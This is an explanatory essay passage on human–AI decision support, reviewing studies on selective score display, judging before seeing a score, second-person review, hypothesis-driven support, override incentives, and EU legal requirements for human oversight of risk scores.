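Withholding a score can improve decisions only if the judge would still be uncertain about the outcome after seeing the score. McLaughlin and Spiess show this with their other example, in which the risk is the average of the two numbers and the judge incurs an extra loss of 1 for a wrongful release when the score is above 50%.

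Without the score, a judge would make 375 mistakes per 1,000 defendants. With it, a judge who suffers no extra loss would make 333, and one who does would make 349. If the tool hid the 40% of scores that fall between 40% and 60%, the second judge would make about 340. Hiding these scores prevents the judge from treating a score of 51% very differently from a score of 49%.

The drawback is that the judge can no longer tell 41% from 59%. A judge who suffered no extra loss would now make 336 mistakes instead of 333. The judge also has to understand that a missing score means a risk of about 50%. A judge who took it to mean low risk would release too many people. A county would need to know how strongly its judges react to the cutoff to tell whether hiding scores would help or harm.

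In this model, adding an explicit recommendation to an exact score can only make decisions worse, because the recommendation carries no new information. But the model assumes that the judge can turn a probability into a decision, and the evidence from homeowners with radon readings suggests that many people struggle to interpret a number alone.

### Advice designed around what people already know

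In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested selective advice on 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good workers, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

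| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Algorithm's best guess for every type | 76.2% |
| Best guess, withheld for two types | 78.8% |
| Advice designed for sales and communications only | 81.6% |
| The same targeted advice, withheld for two types | 80.1% |

Withholding the best guess for two personality types raised accuracy by 2.6 points, but withholding some of the targeted advice brought no further gain. The targeted advice differed from the algorithm's best guess only for type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, so the best guess was to hire them, but these applicants included engineers, whom participants could recognise as good without help. Most of the other type E applicants were bad, so the targeted advice was not to hire type E applicants. Participants often ignored this advice for engineers and followed it for the rest.

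The recommendation that helped people most therefore differed from the decision the algorithm should have made by itself. Designers usually set published cutoffs as if the algorithm were deciding alone. A hospital could instead look for the cases its doctors tend to get wrong and concentrate the advice on those.

The game made this unusually easy, because participants could see a chart of how job and personality type combined, which no judge or doctor has, and nobody would blame them for a mistake. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice got at least one question wrong about how their own algorithm worked. The differences between the kinds of advice were clearer among those who understood their algorithm. A display that gives advice only in some cases has to explain when and why it gives none.

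*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested showing risk scores selectively, with 1,096 online workers who each predicted the risk for 50 defendants. A policy decided when to show the algorithm's estimate, and researchers could check whether that estimate was more accurate than the worker's first answer. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, people relied more on the advice they received when the system withheld some of it, and choosing well which estimates to show made their predictions more accurate.

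### Judging before seeing the score

People who see a score first may start from it and adjust too little, which is called anchoring. Asking for their own judgement before showing them the score should prevent this. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested the idea in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* with 531 online participants, who read short profiles of people sentenced in Pennsylvania. For each profile, participants estimated the chance that the person would be rearrested within three years and predicted whether it would happen.

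After 14 practice cases, participants had access to a risk tool for the next 25. About half saw its estimate together with the profile. The others first answered from the profile alone, then saw the tool's estimate and could revise both answers.

| | Score shown with the profile | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the tool's estimate, before seeing it | – | 18.8 points |
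| Average distance from the tool's estimate, final answer | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Yes-or-no predictions that disagreed with the tool | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Correct yes-or-no predictions | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Average time for all 40 cases | 11.4 minutes | 14.9 minutes |

The people who judged first ended up with predictions closer to the tool's, the opposite of what anchoring would lead us to expect. Their yes-or-no predictions were no more accurate than the other group's, and both groups did worse than the tool, which was right about 66% of the time. On this evidence, judging first takes extra time without any benefit. However, Fogliato and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, people who answered first made better predictions.

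Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared each group with an ideal decision-maker who had the same human and algorithmic predictions. The two groups performed about equally well, but the group that saw the score immediately fell further short of what was possible, because always choosing the better of the two sources would have worked slightly better for that group. The group that judged first also followed the tool at a rate closer to the ideal.

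But judging first didn't help people recognise when the tool was better than they were. In Guo and colleagues' terms, reliance loss was lower and discrimination loss was slightly higher. The comparison is also limited because the people who saw the score immediately never answered those 25 cases unaided, so any measure of how often they gave up their own view relies on an estimate of what it would have been.

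The experiment also shows why a number without a cutoff can be hard to use. The payment rules rewarded people for predicting a new arrest whenever they put the chance above 50%. Only 172 of the 531 participants always did so. When participants put the chance below 50%, they predicted an arrest about a quarter of the time, and most didn't apply a consistent threshold of their own. The experiment didn't include a recommended cutoff, which might have made their decisions more consistent.

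The participants were not judges, and they typically spent about 10 seconds on a case. A doctor who has examined the patient may make a more useful first judgement. The doctor may also find it harder to give up that judgement if, like Almog's Upwork workers, they worry about being seen to change their mind.

### A second person for disagreements

Another approach is to have a person and an AI judge each case independently, so that this person is never asked to weigh the AI's advice. If the two agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined this procedure.

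Berger and colleagues calculated how accurate this procedure would have been, using more than 41,000 recorded decisions from ten datasets, including the rearrest predictions. In every dataset, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because people rarely changed their minds after forming a view.

In a typical 100 cases, the AI was right and the first person wrong in 21, and the AI was wrong and the first person right in 13. In the 21 cases where the AI was right, people who received its advice corrected themselves in about 7, while an independent second person would have sided with the AI in about 15. In the 13 where it was wrong, people who received its advice kept their correct answer in about 10, while the second person would have rejected the AI's answer in only about 6. Compared with giving people the advice, having a second person decide between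 the two answers therefore gains about 8 correct decisions and loses about 4. With a less accurate AI, it could easily reduce the number of correct decisions.

The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital might accept this for biopsies, but a bail court with five-minute hearings might not. The calculation also assumes that the second person hasn't seen the AI's answer, which isn't true of a supervisor who knows that a colleague has overridden the score. The procedure still needs a cutoff, because a risk score has to be converted to a yes or a no before it can be compared with a person's judgment.

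### Evidence in place of a verdict

A display can also help people examine a case without telling them the answer. This goes further than replacing an instruction with a flag, which still marks a case as risky. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) call this approach hypothesis-driven support and test it with 290 people in Britain. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in each set of 16 words. The AI assistance was 70% accurate.

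To analyse the results, Benk and Miller separated two things that affect a person's errors. Sensitivity is the ability to tell sets with the theme from sets without it, and the criterion is how much evidence the person wants before saying that the theme is present. If $H$ is the share of real themes a person accepts and $F$ is the share of false ones, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)],$$

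where $Z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 10% of false ones has a sensitivity of 1.28 and a criterion of 0.64. If the criterion fell by 0.19 and sensitivity stayed the same, that person would accept about 58% of real themes and 14% of false ones.

| Support | Change in criterion, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
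| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three designs with a recommendation led people to accept a theme on weaker evidence, and none significantly improved their ability to tell real themes from false ones. Adding the exploration tool to a recommendation didn't prevent people from accepting weaker evidence. People who used the tool without a recommendation required about as much evidence as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

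The shift that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias isn't necessarily harmful. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so accepting weaker evidence may have been an improvement. A hospital that misses too many cancers might want the same shift, but a police force trying to avoid false accusations would not. The case for hypothesis-driven support is weaker than it looks in the table, because its effect differed from that of a plain recommendation by only 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06.

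The best form of support may depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had people solve either visual puzzles or law-school logic questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. On the logic questions, people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation written by a language model got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 47.0% for those who saw the answer and the AI's probability for each option.

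On the visual puzzles, every kind of support raised accuracy from about 25% to between 54% and 61%, with no significant differences between them. In a separate experiment with similar puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. These results may differ from those on the logic questions because readers can check a written argument about a logic question step by step, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify.

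The study by Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, too few to settle which format suits which task. Even with the best explanations, people accepted or failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. A risk score also differs from a logic question, because no one can prove by argument whether a particular defendant will come back to court. The results are a reason to test a display on the decision it is meant to support, and to measure how often people correct the tool's errors as well as how much they like the display.

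### Reasons and reviews

Whatever a screen shows, people will override a cutoff less often if overriding it takes extra work. Suppose the judge with the 25% threshold considers writing down a reason a fifth as bad as a wrongful detention. If only overrides need a reason, the judge will detain above a 20% risk when the tool recommends detention, but only above a 30% risk when it recommends release. If every decision needs a reason, the extra work is the same either way, so the threshold stays at 25%.

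Requiring a reason might still improve decisions if it made people think, or if a court could learn from the reasons what its tool was missing. Whether it helps depends on what counts as a reason, and Kentucky accepted one as short as "flight risk". Pennsylvania, like Virginia, requires judges to justify departures from its sentencing guidelines in writing, as Fogliato and colleagues note. None of these states varied the requirement, so we can't tell from their records how much it changed decisions.

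Review by a supervisor adds a second person's judgement, but that person might disapprove of an override. The effect of review seems to vary. Allegheny County's staff often overrode the default despite it, while US immigration officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Supervisors who review only overrides can catch careless departures from the cutoff but not careless decisions to follow it.

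McLaughlin and Spiess say that people follow recommendations too closely partly because their decisions are audited after bad outcomes. An agency could instead review a random sample of all decisions before anyone knows how they turned out. This should make people less afraid to override the tool, though it would take staff time and nobody seems to have tested it.

### Legal duties

EU law makes it harder for an organisation to treat a person's signature as proof of human judgement. Its data protection rules generally prohibit decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The prohibition can therefore apply to a credit agency even when a bank employee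 makes the final decision.

The ruling doesn't specify how much reliance on a score is too much. A bank could measure how much its loan officers rely on the score by recording their assessments before showing it, then checking how often it changed the decision. A high refusal rate among people with low scores is weaker evidence, because a careful officer might refuse most of them anyway.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand and override them, but it does not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation has delayed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The oversight duty itself has not changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly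 cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

The power to override a score does little for people who fear the consequences of using it. A system could meet the requirement by having a clearly marked override button, even if the employer criticised everyone who pressed it and turned out to be wrong. Telling staff about automation bias may not help much either if they knowingly follow the cutoff to protect themselves.

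The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Berger and colleagues' procedure also uses a second person, but the Act requires one even when the first person agrees with the system.
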